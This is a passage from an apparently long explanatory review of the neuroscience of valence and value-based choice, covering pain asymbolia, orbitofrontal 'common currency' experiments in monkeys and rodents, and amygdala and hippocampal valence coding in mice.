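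The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that the damage disconnects sensory cortex from the amygdala and related areas, so sensory cortex still registers the pain but the pain causes no distress. On this account, the unpleasantness of pain is separate from the sensation. That would remove one obstacle to a shared code, because pain and a foul taste could then have the same unpleasantness.

The condition doesn't show that pain and other unpleasant experiences share a code, though, because the damage might remove a form of distress that only pain produces. Researchers would need to know whether the same patients still dislike foul smells and bad news. If a shared system for unpleasantness had failed, these should bother them less too.

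Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described the best-known group of patients, six people, in 1988. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, none of the six withdrew from painful stimuli or reacted to threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats. The patients seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to protect themselves. Since threats aren't painful, the patients had apparently lost more than the unpleasantness of pain.

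What patients with pain asymbolia have lost is open to dispute. Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience. An Interoceptive Active Inference Account*, argues that they feel detached from their pain, as if it were happening in their body but not to them. He suggests that the brain predicts that an injury will cause distress, and that when the distress doesn't come because the anterior insula is underactive, the pain no longer seems to belong to the person. This explains why the patients don't react to threats, since a threat to a body matters less to someone who doesn't feel that the body is their own. If Gerrans is right, asymbolia involves the sense of self as much as valence, so it is a poor test of whether a pain can lose its unpleasantness while everything else stays the same.

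The link between the insula and the unpleasantness of pain is uncertain. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* says that damage to the insula can produce asymbolia, and that damage to the anterior cingulate reduces pain's unpleasantness but not its sensory side. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain and was still distressed by pain. It also points out that the damage in Berthier's patients often extended beyond the insula, and that no later study had replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage.

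This patient is a problem for any theory that places the unpleasantness of pain in one of these regions. The insula, cingulate and amygdala all contributed to the common model, yet pain remained unpleasant without most of them. Either other regions can also produce unpleasantness, or activity in these three correlates with it without producing it.

### What each reading leaves unexplained

A brain pattern learned from burns, pressure, noises and pictures also responds to salty water, which would be hard to explain if pain, other unpleasant experiences and pleasure had entirely separate systems. The pattern could reflect how people tense up or prepare to withdraw during any unpleasant experience, rather than the feeling itself. Even then, the brain would have a common response to unpleasant experiences.

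A single shared system accounts less well for pleasure than for unpleasant experiences other than pain. The common model hardly responds to pleasant pictures, although they should shift its response in the opposite direction from unpleasant ones if pleasure and unpleasantness were two ends of one dimension. Some effects of opioids also fit the idea poorly. Drugs that act on the kappa receptor, a relative of the mu receptor, relieve pain but make people and animals feel worse, which should not happen if relieving pain meant moving along that dimension towards pleasure. One gene-deletion experiment also separated two effects of mu-opioids. Their pain relief depended on an intact serotonin system in the brain, but their rewarding effect did not.

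The evidence best fits a partly shared code for unpleasantness, in addition to codes for particular kinds of experience such as pain. Whether pleasure is the opposite end of that shared code is much less certain. The chilli and chocolate experiment found a faint signal that could represent a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, but salience was easier to detect.

A brain with separate codes for pain and pleasure would still have to weigh one against the other. People who love very hot curry put up with the burn for the sake of the meal, but only up to some level of spice. Separate codes for the burn and the enjoyment don't explain how they decide where to stop.

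## Whether choice requires a common currency

The problem of how much burn to accept for a good curry is a general one. Food, safety, warmth and company have little in common, yet animals regularly give up some of one to get more of another. Many scientists have concluded that brains can do this only by converting everything into a single quantity. The argument has three steps:

1. Animals trade unlike goods against one another.
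2. Their trades are consistent, so they choose as if they had placed every option on one scale.
3. The best explanation is that their brains work out where each option falls on such a scale and compare the results.

Few people dispute the first step. The disagreements are about how often the second is true, and whether the third follows from it.

### From animal behaviour to neuroeconomics

In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly described a "behavioural final common path". An animal can't walk towards food and water at once, so all its motives compete for the same muscles. In a survey of claims about common currencies, the philosopher David Spurrett (2014) lists an argument from this bottleneck as one of three for a currency inside the brain. The other two are that a currency best explains orderly behaviour, and that neuroscientists have more or less observed one.

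Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure: the common currency*, answered McFarland and Sibly by proposing that the currency is pleasure. An animal would settle every trade-off by doing whatever brings the most pleasure. Valence would then be the same thing as the value that guides choice. But Cabanac measures pleasure by ratings in people and by choices in animals. This makes the theory hard to refute in animals, because whatever an animal chooses counts as more pleasant.

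Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover had rats choose between tasty rewards and rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts. From this, Shizgal and Conover concluded in 1996 that orderly choice requires the brain to represent all the competing goods on one dimension.

Economists had long held that people choose as if they had put their options on a common scale, but most made no claim about whether the scale was real. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, looked for it in the brain. Their meta-analysis of imaging studies suggested that part of the vmPFC is the main area that represents it.

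Spurrett argues that these authors are not all making the same claim. He calls a currency "ultimate" if it describes the pattern in an animal's choices, and "proximal" if it is part of the process that produces them. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* shows how an orderly pattern can exist without a proximal currency. It eats almost any animal matter it bumps into, including other slugs' eggs, but it doesn't eat its own while laying, because laying releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. The slug therefore acts as if it values its offspring above a meal, without comparing the two.

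The slug's way of choosing is a weak alternative to a common currency, though, because the slug never trades one good off against another, and no number of eggs would change its behaviour. A better alternative would have to reproduce choices that depend on how much of each good is available.

### Three juices and their exchange rates

Suppose a monkey is indifferent between 1 drop of grape juice and 2 drops of apple juice, and between 1 drop of apple juice and 3 drops of water. If the monkey is consistent, 1 drop of grape juice must be worth 6 drops of water. Three numbers then predict all its choices: 6 for a drop of grape juice, 3 for apple juice and 1 for water.

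A second monkey could make the same choices using a separate rule for each pair. It chooses grape juice over apple juice if there are fewer than 2 drops of apple juice per drop of grape juice. It chooses apple juice over water if there are fewer than 3 drops of water per drop of apple juice, and grape juice over water if there are fewer than 6 drops of water per drop of grape juice.

| Offer | Values | First monkey takes | Ratio and cut-off | Second monkey takes |
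|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grape or 5 apple | 12 and 15 | apple | 2.5, above 2 | apple |
| 4 apple or 10 water | 12 and 10 | apple | 2.5, below 3 | apple |
| 2 grape or 13 water | 12 and 13 | water | 6.5, above 6 | water |

The second monkey never works out what anything is worth. It only checks whether a ratio is above or below a cut-off.

The first monkey's choices can't contradict each other because they all come from the same three numbers, while the second monkey's choices are consistent only because its cut-offs happen to fit together. If the second monkey's cut-off for water against grape juice were 4 instead of 6, it would choose 10 drops of grape over 19 of apple, 19 of apple over 50 of water, and 50 of water over 10 of grape. A trader could then charge it a little for each swap and repeatedly return it to the drink it started with, which economists call a money pump.

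The more goods there are, the less likely separate rules are to fit together by chance. Six goods make 15 pairs, so the second monkey would need 15 cut-offs, while the first would need only five numbers, with the sixth good as the unit. Consistent exchange rates are therefore evidence for a scale, but not proof, because experience with the same goods might have shaped all the rules in compatible ways.

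Changing the value of one good would be a better test. If the first monkey drinks enough grape juice to halve the juice's value, both exchange rates involving grape juice should halve immediately. The second monkey would have to adjust its two grape juice rules separately.

An animal can choose consistently without having an exchange rate between safety and food. Suppose it always takes the safer option and considers food only when two options are equally safe. Its choices never contradict each other, but no amount of food makes up for the slightest extra danger. Spurrett cites John Rawls as a philosopher who ranks some values above others in this absolute way. If safety and food both vary continuously, the animal's choices can't be reproduced by giving each option a single number. The second step of the argument therefore requires animals to be willing to trade one good for another, as well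 as to be consistent.

### Juice values in single neurons

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad ran an experiment much like the example and published it in 2006. Monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts while the researchers recorded from single neurons in the OFC. The researchers inferred each juice's relative value from the choices and then looked for neurons that tracked it. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis describes three groups:

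- Offer value cells track the value of one of the options.
- Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses.
- Chosen juice cells indicate which juice that is.

The value signals did not depend on which side a juice was on or how the monkey had to move to get it.

Chosen value cells are the best evidence that the brain computes exchange rates. In the example, such a cell should respond equally to 1 drop of grape juice and 2 drops of apple juice. This is a common currency in the full sense, because you can't tell from the response which juice the monkey chose. But these cells track the value of the chosen juice, so their signal depends on the choice and probably isn't an input to it.

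Offer value cells are the more likely input to the choice, but each represents the value of only one good. They are also harder to interpret, because a juice's value rises with its amount. A neuron that tracked only the amount of grape juice would look much like one that tracked its value.

In a second experiment by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, some neurons responded to a juice the same way whatever the alternative was. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) uses a restaurant menu to explain why this matters. If steak has the same value beside salmon as beside lobster, a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon will also prefer lobster to salmon.

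In other recordings, however, OFC neurons' responses to an option depend on the alternatives. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe a 1999 experiment in which OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward paired with a better one, but strongly to the same reward paired with a worse one. They argue that most later findings also show this dependence. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), monkeys saw two options in turn. When the second appeared, many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two.

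Offer value cells adapt to the range of values available. Suppose a cell fires at most 20 spikes a second. If a monkey can be offered up to 10 drops of grape juice, each drop adds 2 spikes a second. If the maximum is 20 drops, each adds only 1. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that this adaptation would bias choices unless something corrected for it. But monkeys kept the same preferences when the range changed, so the circuit must correct for it somewhere.

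Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the cells encode preferences between the available options. The signal would then result from the comparison and would not show what the brain compared. The stable preferences are consistent with both accounts, because a monkey with a rule for each pair would also keep its preferences when the range changed.

Hayden and Niv also suggest that some neurons that appear to encode value may just identify the option. Suppose a neuron fires at a different rate for each of three options, for reasons unrelated to value. The three rates can come in six orders, one of which matches the order of value and one of which reverses it, so a third of such neurons would have firing rates that seem to rise or fall with value. With four options, one in twelve would. The objection is weaker for experiments that offer each juice in many amounts.

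### Bids for food, money and trinkets

Human imaging studies can include a wider variety of goods. In one experiment, 13 people bid up to €4 for an 80% chance of getting a snack, a sum of money or a non-food consumer item. The researchers removed the average activity signal, leaving only the finer pattern. They then trained a decoder to tell high bids from low ones in one category and tested it on the others.

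In part of the medial prefrontal cortex, just above the medial OFC, a decoder trained on any one of the three categories could predict value in either of the other two. The medial OFC itself had codes for single categories, with food towards the back and trinkets towards the front. The researchers found no separate code for money. Data from an earlier experiment showed the same layout. Like codes for a single sense, codes for a single category would let the brain change some values without changing others, as when thirst makes a drink more valuable but not a book.

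The evidence for the shared code is weaker. People pressed a button to bid but did nothing to bid zero, so the decoder might have detected preparation to move. When the researchers left out the zero bids, the signal was significant only at a more lenient threshold. The earlier experiment is less open to this objection because it required a response on every trial. A harder problem, as with the written and spoken lotteries, is that a region representing only a number, in this case the upcoming bid, would pass all six tests. This experiment also could not separate value from salience, because nothing on offer was unpleasant.

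*Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses between abstract desirability and food incentive* (Chen and Wang, 2026) looked for a common signal across even more varied desires. Ten people judged how much they wanted to own objects, take part in events, or become the person in a picture. They also judged how much they wanted various foods, once after about 18 hours without eating and once after a buffet.

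At a lenient threshold, wanting objects, events and people all seemed to activate medial frontal areas, but a formal test found no area that all three activated. The maps for these desires and for food shared no voxels above threshold.

These results are only weak evidence against a shared code. Chen and Wang compared average responses and did not test whether a pattern learned from one kind of desire carried over to another. They also checked whether people with stronger responses to desirable things had stronger responses to the value of food. In the medial OFC, the correlation was 0.605 (P = 0.064). With ten people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.89, which includes both no relationship and a very close one. The direction of the correlation is also hard to interpret, because the food ratings ran from 1 ("desirable") to 3 ("undesirable").

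### A common scale may be enough

In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Rolls (2025) accepts that the OFC puts the values of different rewards on the same scale, but argues that each remains the value of a specific reward and is not converted to a common currency. He places the choice itself further on, in area 10 of the vmPFC.

Grabenhorst and Rolls propose in *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex* that "attractor networks" choose between options. In a simple network with two options, each option has its own group of neurons. Each group excites itself and suppresses the other, so a small lead grows until one group is active and the other is silent. If grape juice drives its group with a strength of 12 and apple juice drives its group with a strength of 15, the apple group will usually win. The inputs must be on the same scale for the better option to win, but no neuron has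 to represent "15" without also indicating apple juice.

Keeping the labels has a practical advantage. An animal that knew only that it had chosen something worth 15 wouldn't know where to reach.

The network shows that choosing the better of two goods doesn't require a common currency. The need to add unlike things together is a better reason to have one. A hungry animal may have to choose between a large meal at the end of a long climb and a small meal nearby, and it has to count the food and the effort towards the same total. The finding that rats treated a taste and brain stimulation as roughly additive is therefore better evidence for a common currency than any choice between two single goods.

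Hayden and Niv suggest a similar test for neurons. If OFC cells encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should evoke the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tested this. Cells that tracked the total volume of juice rather than its value would also respond this way, so a stronger test would offer two different goods together and compare the activity with that evoked by a third good worth as much as the two combined.

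### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but they argue that it usually doesn't. They define value strictly, as a number that measures an item's worth in units that apply to every kind of good, so a ranking alone doesn't count.

Someone may choose as if they were comparing values without actually comparing them. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without working out what either is worth. The economist Milton Friedman similarly pointed out that an expert billiards player makes shots as if he understood the geometry, though he needn't know any.

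People also have ways of choosing that skip values altogether. A person looking for a flat could pick the one that wins on the most features:

| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A person might choose between two flats by picking the one that is better on more features. If flat A beats B on price and size, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on size and location, the person will firmly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale could rank all three flats to match these preferences. Hayden and Niv report that people in experiments who have to uncover information about their options tend to compare them feature by feature. If they were working out each option's value in turn, they would uncover everything about one option before moving on to the next.

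This is good evidence that people don't always use a common scale. But the method works only when somebody has already listed the features. It also doesn't account for how much better one option is on each feature, so it can't explain why a monkey takes 5 drops of apple juice over 2 drops of grape, but not 3 over 2.

Their main alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from reward. With some of its methods, an agent learns which action to take without learning what each action is worth. In the "actor-critic" method, the critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat what it just did if the outcome is better than predicted, and less likely if it is worse.

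Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. It then always takes the third action, and no other policy would bring more juice. But the fourth action, which brings as much juice as the third, has the same strength as the first, which brings the least.

Hayden and Niv describe an experiment whose results fit this kind of learning. People learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. Suppose the first pair won a point 75% and 25% of the time, and the second pair lost a point 25% and 75% of the time. The option that wins less often is then worth +0.25 points on average, and the option that loses less often is worth −0.25. When people later chose between these two, they tended to take the one that loses. This makes sense if they had learned to choose one option and avoid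 the other within each pair, and carried those habits into the new choice.

A value account can explain the same mistake if people learn values relative to each pair's average. The worse option in the winning pair, which averages +0.5, then has a relative value of −0.25, while the better option in the losing pair, which averages −0.5, has a relative value of +0.25. Under either explanation, the result counts against a fixed scale that applies everywhere. It also fits poorly with the idea that brains keep a single neutral point between good and bad.

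Hayden and Niv's actor-critic alternative does without stored values for the options, but it still needs a single measure of how good outcomes are. To learn from both food and water, the critic has to compare each with the same prediction, so the rewards must already be in the same units. They concede that such learning models presuppose a common currency for reward in this sense, though not one with all the properties that economists require.

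### Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex

Recordings and scans show only that activity correlates with value. To find out whether choices depend on that activity, researchers have to change it.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, did this with six rats. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the rats which flavours of food pellet were on offer and how many of each. The rats had stable and consistent exchange rates between flavours, so they met the conditions in the second step of the argument. The team had made neurons in the medial OFC sensitive to light so that a laser could silence them from the start of a trial until the rat chose.

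Silencing this region hardly changed the rats' exchange rate between the flavours. One pellet of the preferred flavour was worth 1.649 of the other with the laser off and 1.650 with it on (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 1.74). In sessions where the rats had stronger preferences, the figures were 2.03 and 2.04. If the region supplied the values of the flavours, silencing it should have left the rats choosing by number alone, with an exchange rate of 1 to 1. Silencing did impair the same rats on another task, so the method was working. The team had earlier silenced the lateral OFC, also without affecting choice.

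Gardner and colleagues conclude that several overlapping circuits can support this kind of choice. They silenced one part of the orbitofrontal cortex at a time, so another part may have taken over. The rats were also well trained and may have relied on learned rules for familiar flavours.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, got a different result when they silenced the lateral orbital area in mice choosing between juices. The relative values of the juices changed erratically and the mice's choices became more variable. Differences between rodents and monkeys therefore can't fully explain the disagreement.

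The strongest evidence that the OFC influences choice comes from electrical stimulation in two monkeys. A current excites all the cells near the electrode, so researchers can't use it to raise the value of grape juice alone. Padoa-Schioppa's team instead relied on the fact that these cells adapt their firing to the range of values on offer. Suppose the cells for each juice fire up to 20 spikes a second, and offers are worth up to 10 units for grape juice but only 5 for apple. One extra spike a second then corresponds to 0.5 units of value for grape juice and 0.25 for apple. Adding two spikes a second to every cell raises the apparent value of grape juice by 1 unit and apple juice by only 0.5, so choices should shift towards grape.

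Over 96 sessions, weak stimulation tended to shift choices towards the juice with the larger range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was about 0.34, so the ranges explain only about 12% of the variation between sessions. The correlation was at least 0.45 in 31 sessions where the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly between the juices, which makes it unlikely that stimulation just made them choose a juice they already preferred. Stronger currents made their choices more erratic.

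WashU Medicine, part of the team's university, says the result shows that values computed in the OFC are a necessary part of making a choice. The weak-current result does not establish this, because a false signal in the OFC might distort choices that other regions could have made without the OFC. This may partly explain why stimulation affected monkeys while silencing did not affect rats. The erratic choices under strong currents are better evidence that the OFC is needed, though a strong current may also disturb regions connected to it.

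The shift is evidence against the most sceptical reading of the recordings, that OFC cells only reflect a decision made elsewhere. If that were so, stimulating them should not have moved choices in the direction predicted from the ranges. But the prediction relies on offer value cells, each of which encodes the value of a particular juice, so the result supports a common scale more than a currency that doesn't identify the juice.

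Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation of the OFC could disrupt the comparison of values without changing the values themselves. This fits poorly with a strict division in which the OFC supplies values and the vmPFC compares them, and makes it harder to say where the comparison takes place.

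### Choosing something and enjoying it

Even if brains use a common currency for choice, it need not be valence. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not to how pleasant they consciously find it. Hayden and Niv's definition of value also covers only wanting, and Chen and Wang told their volunteers to judge how much they wanted things, not how much they would like them.

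People sometimes choose things they find unpleasant. A sick person may pay a lot for medicine that tastes disgusting. Spurrett gives the example of mountaineers, who work hard to do something that causes them considerable pain. He adds that most neuroscientists who study reward now think that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain processes, and that only wanting is a plausible guide to behaviour. This view directly conflicts with Cabanac's theory.

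Cabanac could reply that the medicine brings more pleasure overall, once the person is well. The mountaineer may likewise enjoy the summit, or the memory of it, enough to make up for the climb. But then the value that guides the choice is a forecast of total pleasure over days or years, whereas valence is how good or bad the medicine tastes now. The two can have opposite signs at the same moment. While people grimace at the medicine, a decoder trained on what they would pay for it should give a high score, and one trained on pleasantness a low score.

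Grabenhorst and Rolls argue that the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex represent expected value and experienced pleasure on a common scale, though the two could still be different quantities. Most of the choice experiments can't test whether they share a scale, because the options are snacks and juices, for which value and pleasantness rise together.

The brain may put good and bad on a single scale when people have to choose, even if people do not feel them on a single scale the rest of the time. This could help explain why value signals appear in or near the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) when people make choices, although activity there did not follow a single scale from foul to pleasant when people only sniffed and rated smells.

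## Valence in the neurons and circuits of animals

A scanner voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so it can't show what any one of them does. In animals, researchers can record single neurons with fine electrodes. They can also give neurons a protein that glows brighter when they are active, and watch many neurons at once through a lens implanted in the brain.

Animals can't rate how pleasant something is, so researchers rely on behaviour. Tye (2018), in *Neural Circuit Motifs in Valence Processing*, defines valence as the sign of an animal's internal state, positive if the state supports approach and negative if it supports avoidance. She accepts that nobody can reliably measure the feeling itself, even in people. Her definition doesn't require a graded scale from bad to good, because a sign has only two values. A neuron that fired for good things and stayed silent for bad ones would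 count as encoding valence, even if it fired equally for a small reward and a large one.

### What makes a neuron a valence neuron

In *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, Mohanta and Tye (2025) set two minimum requirements for saying that a neuron encodes valence. The neuron must respond differently to good and bad stimuli, and sensory features, such as whether the stimulus is a taste or a smell, must not explain the difference. Three imaginary neurons in a male mouse, with responses given in spikes per second, show why the second requirement matters.

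| Stimulus | Valence neuron | Odour neuron | Sugar neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Scent of a female | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Tail shock | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scent of a predator | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Researchers can't distinguish the valence neuron from the sugar neuron if they test only sugar water and a shock, or from the odour neuron if they test only the female's scent and a shock. They can distinguish all three neurons by testing all four stimuli.

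Testing more stimuli doesn't rule out every other explanation, because good things tend to share other properties. For example, a male mouse moves towards both sugar water and a female, so the "valence neuron" might be responding to movement instead. Researchers can also keep the stimulus the same and change its valence.

*Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits*, a review by the neuroscientist Daniel Salzman and his colleagues, describes their experiments with monkeys. The monkeys learned that some abstract pictures came before a sip of water and others before a puff of air to the face. The researchers then swapped the outcomes. A neuron that responds to a picture's shape should keep responding to the same picture after the swap, while one that responds to the outcome it predicts should switch to the other picture.

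In 2006, Joseph Paton, Salzman and colleagues reported that many neurons in the amygdala changed their response to a picture when the outcome it predicted changed. Some fired more for whichever picture predicted water, and others for whichever predicted the air puff. In 2009, Sara Morrison and Salzman reported that the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) also has both types, and that single neurons there carry information about both reward and punishment. The two types are mixed together in both regions.

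The swap shows that the neurons weren't responding to features of the pictures, but they could still have been responding to features of the outcomes. Because the experiment used only one reward and one punishment, a neuron that signalled "water is coming" would look the same as one that signalled "something good is coming". The recordings of monkeys choosing between juices did include several goods, but nothing unpleasant.

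Because the two types of neuron are mixed together, brain scans can make a region look more one-sided than its neurons are. Suppose that in every voxel 60% of the valence neurons respond only to bad things and 40% only to good things. If each active neuron adds one unit to the signal, a hundred such neurons give 60 units for a bad picture and 40 for a good one, so every voxel responds more to bad pictures. Almost all the voxels Bo and colleagues measured in the core of the amygdala favoured unpleasant pictures, but the neurons there could be much more evenly divided.

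### Food and shock in the central amygdala

Kong, Ancell and colleagues (2025), in *Valence and salience encoding in the central amygdala*, measured how many neurons in that region encode valence and how many encode salience. Ten mice learned that one cue came before a food pellet and another before a foot shock. The team followed 303 neurons through both kinds of training. They classed a neuron as encoding salience if food and shock both raised its activity or both lowered it, and as encoding valence if its responses to food and shock differed. By this standard, 65% of the neurons encoded valence and 15% encoded salience.

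Most of the "valence" neurons responded to food or shock but not both. The table separates them from the neurons that responded to the two in opposite directions. It also shows how many neurons each group would contain if responses to food and shock were independent, calculated by multiplying the share of neurons with each response to food by the share with each response to shock.

| Response | Neurons found | Expected if unrelated |
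|---|---|---|
| Same direction for food and shock | 46 | 46 |
| Opposite directions | 41 | 41 |
| Food only | 110 | 110 |
| Shock only | 47 | 47 |
| Neither | 59 | 59 |

The two columns are identical, so a neuron's response to food does not predict its response to shock. More neurons than expected should respond to the two in opposite directions if the region mainly placed events on a line from bad to good, and in the same direction if it mainly registered salience. We would expect unrelated responses if good and bad had separate axes, as in Code B in the first section. A mixture of valence and salience neurons could give the same counts, but only if the two kinds balanced almost exactly.

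The counts also can't show how many neurons meet Mohanta and Tye's second requirement, because the experiment used only one good event and one bad one. Eating a pellet takes longer than receiving a shock and involves different movements, and neurons excited by food did peak later than neurons excited by shock. Some of the 65% may respond to chewing or to pain rather than to good and bad in general.

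The cues had much less effect than the events. Of the neurons, 19% responded differently to the two cues, 2% responded to both in the same way, and 79% responded to neither. At least in this region, more neurons seem to signal current events than upcoming ones.

Other recordings suggest that the amygdala also carries a salience signal. According to *Amygdala neural activity reflects spatial attention towards stimuli promising reward*, a monkey's expectations change the amygdala's responses to rewards and punishments similarly. If these responses signaled how much better or worse an outcome was than expected, expectations would change them in opposite directions.

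### Two clusters that silence each other

Separate groups of neurons for good and bad can still behave much like a single dimension if each group suppresses the other. *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters* (Hagihara and Lüthi, 2024) describes two small clusters of inhibitory neurons in the mouse amygdala, one above the other, that suppress each other through direct connections.

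In the upper cluster, 78.7% of the neurons became more active during a foot shock of the strength that researchers commonly use to teach mice fear. Stronger shocks produced larger responses. Almost none of these neurons became more active when hungry mice drank sugar water or condensed milk. In the lower cluster, 42.3% responded to the drinks, and most did not become more active during the shock.

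The team then let the mice eat freely for a day and offered the same drinks again. The lower cluster's responses fell sharply, so they can't reflect taste alone. They don't reflect value alone either, because some neurons responded more to one drink than to the other, even though the team had adjusted the milk so that mice liked the two about equally.

Hagihara and Lüthi link the clusters to the opponent-process theory of the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit, which holds that the end of something bad feels good and the end of something good feels bad. The team had earlier found that the lower cluster became active when an expected shock did not arrive. In the new recordings, 4.2% of the lower cluster's neurons fired when a shock ended. When the upper cluster goes quiet, it stops suppressing the lower one, whose activity may then briefly rebound.

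This mechanism could produce relief without a single scale. The account is incomplete because the theory also predicts that the upper cluster responds when an expected reward fails to arrive, and the team has not tested this. The only unpleasant event in these recordings was a shock, so they can't show whether the upper cluster also handles bad tastes or smells.

Some cells respond to good and bad events in opposite directions. Hagihara and Lüthi note that rewards excite many dopamine neurons in the midbrain and unpleasant events inhibit them, while certain stress-related neurons in the hypothalamus do the reverse. Both kinds of event activate some acetylcholine-releasing neurons in the basal forebrain. Different cell types therefore resemble each of the three codes in the first section, so whether the brain appears to put good and bad on one line may depend on which cells researchers record.

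### Shared signals and separate lines

Mohanta and Tye describe two ways to connect a stimulus to a response. In one, signals from all the senses converge on neurons that encode only whether the stimulus is good or bad. Chocolate milk and the scent of a female would then produce similar activity in these neurons, and the animal would approach both. In the other, each stimulus has its own pathway to its own response, with no shared valence signal.

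A shared signal makes it easier to generalize. Mohanta and Tye give the example of someone who survives a lion attack and is then better prepared to avoid a tiger. But a mate and a sweet drink are both good and call for different actions, so a signal that encoded only "good" would not be enough to guide behaviour. Separate lines preserve the difference between the two, and they are also faster.

Labeled lines are inflexible. As Tye pointed out in her earlier review, an animal can't weigh one motive against another if the lines carrying them never meet. Labeled lines also can't easily explain why salt tastes good to an animal that lacks it and bad to one that doesn't, or how people come to like coffee.

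Mohanta and Tye nevertheless expect that most of the brain tissue involved in valence works by fairly direct lines from stimulus to response. They include the smell and taste areas of the cortex and the hippocampus in this group. They list the basolateral amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain's dopamine area among the regions with a shared signal. If they are right, the brain usually handles good and bad without a code that works across senses, and only certain regions use one.

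The two designs can also occur in sequence along the same pathway. *Transformation of valence signaling in a mouse striatopallidal circuit* compares the olfactory tubercle, which receives signals about smells, with the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the tubercle. Neurons in the tubercle mainly encoded which odour was present. Activity in the pallidum reflected whether the odour predicted a reward and carried little information about which odour it was. Different neurons in the pallidum tracked how vigorously the mice licked, so movement can't explain the reward signal. This is a clear example of a brain discarding an odour's identity, as a common currency would require, but a reward signal need not distinguish an unpleasant odour from a neutral one.

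Tye's earlier review includes designs between these extremes. In one, the same information enters a region and leaves by different routes. For example, basolateral amygdala neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens tend to support reward, while those that project to part of the central amygdala tend to drive avoidance. When animals learn to expect a reward or a shock, the connections onto these two groups change in opposite directions.

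In another arrangement, opposing signals reach the same cells. Both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus project to the midbrain's dopamine area. Activating the inhibitory ones is rewarding, and activating the excitatory ones is aversive. A target cell that receives both could combine them into one net signal that represents reward and aversion on a single dimension.

Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can adjust any of these circuits. *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo- striaterminalis circuits* (Lim and Ogundele, 2026) reports that changing the activity of serotonin fibres in mice changed the timing of neurons' responses to odours in the central amygdala and a connected region. The mice were anaesthetised and were exposed to one attractive odour and one aversive one, so the results may concern the processing of those two odours more than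 valence.

### Looking for valence in the hippocampus

The ventral hippocampus seemed a likely place for a shared signal. Damaging or stimulating it changes how animals respond to threats and rewards, and several researchers had proposed that it contains separate groups of neurons for good and bad events. *Representations of stimulus meaning in the hippocampus* (Biane, Ladow and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in mice with six kinds of experiment.

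They began with the four stimuli in the table of imaginary neurons, using coyote odour as the predator's scent. Each stimulus activated between 20% and 35% of the neurons. Of the neurons that responded to more than one stimulus, 78% responded to both good and bad ones. If each stimulus had activated a random selection of neurons, the figure would have been between 72% and 76%, so the neurons were not grouped by valence.

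The team also trained a decoder to tell sugar water from a shock, but it did no better than chance at telling the female's scent from the coyote's. A decoder trained to tell one of the scents from either sugar water or the shock did work on the remaining two stimuli. The recordings could therefore reveal a shared code for smell, so they should also have revealed a shared code for valence of similar strength.

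A weaker valence signal may exist within taste. When sugar and umami were treated as good and bitter and sour as bad, a valence decoder generalized across tastes with 54.3% accuracy, slightly better than chance. But Biane and colleagues point out that mice move their mouths and bodies differently when they drink something unpleasant, which could explain the result.

The results from another set of liquids are harder to interpret. A decoder trained on one pair of liquids from a set of vanilla milk, chocolate milk, bitter quinine and strong salt solution could generalize to another pair. The team attributes this to taste quality, since the milks activate sweet pathways while quinine and strong salt activate bitter ones. But taste quality and valence coincided in these four liquids, so valence could also explain the result. Taste quality is still the more likely explanation, because the valence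 code failed when the team included good and bad odours, and it was very weak when all four tastes used different pathways.

The clearest test changed the valence of one drink. Mice that had liked vanilla milk received an injection that made them ill after drinking it, and they avoided the milk from then on. Hippocampal activity for the milk then became easier to distinguish from activity for strong salt, whereas the two should have become more similar if the hippocampus encoded valence. A decoder trained before the illness could still identify the milk afterwards.

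Learned signals also provided evidence against a shared code for "bad". Mice learned that one odour predicted a weak shock, another a strong shock and a third sugar water. As they learned, the neural patterns for the two shock odours became more distinct, whereas a shared code should have made them more similar.

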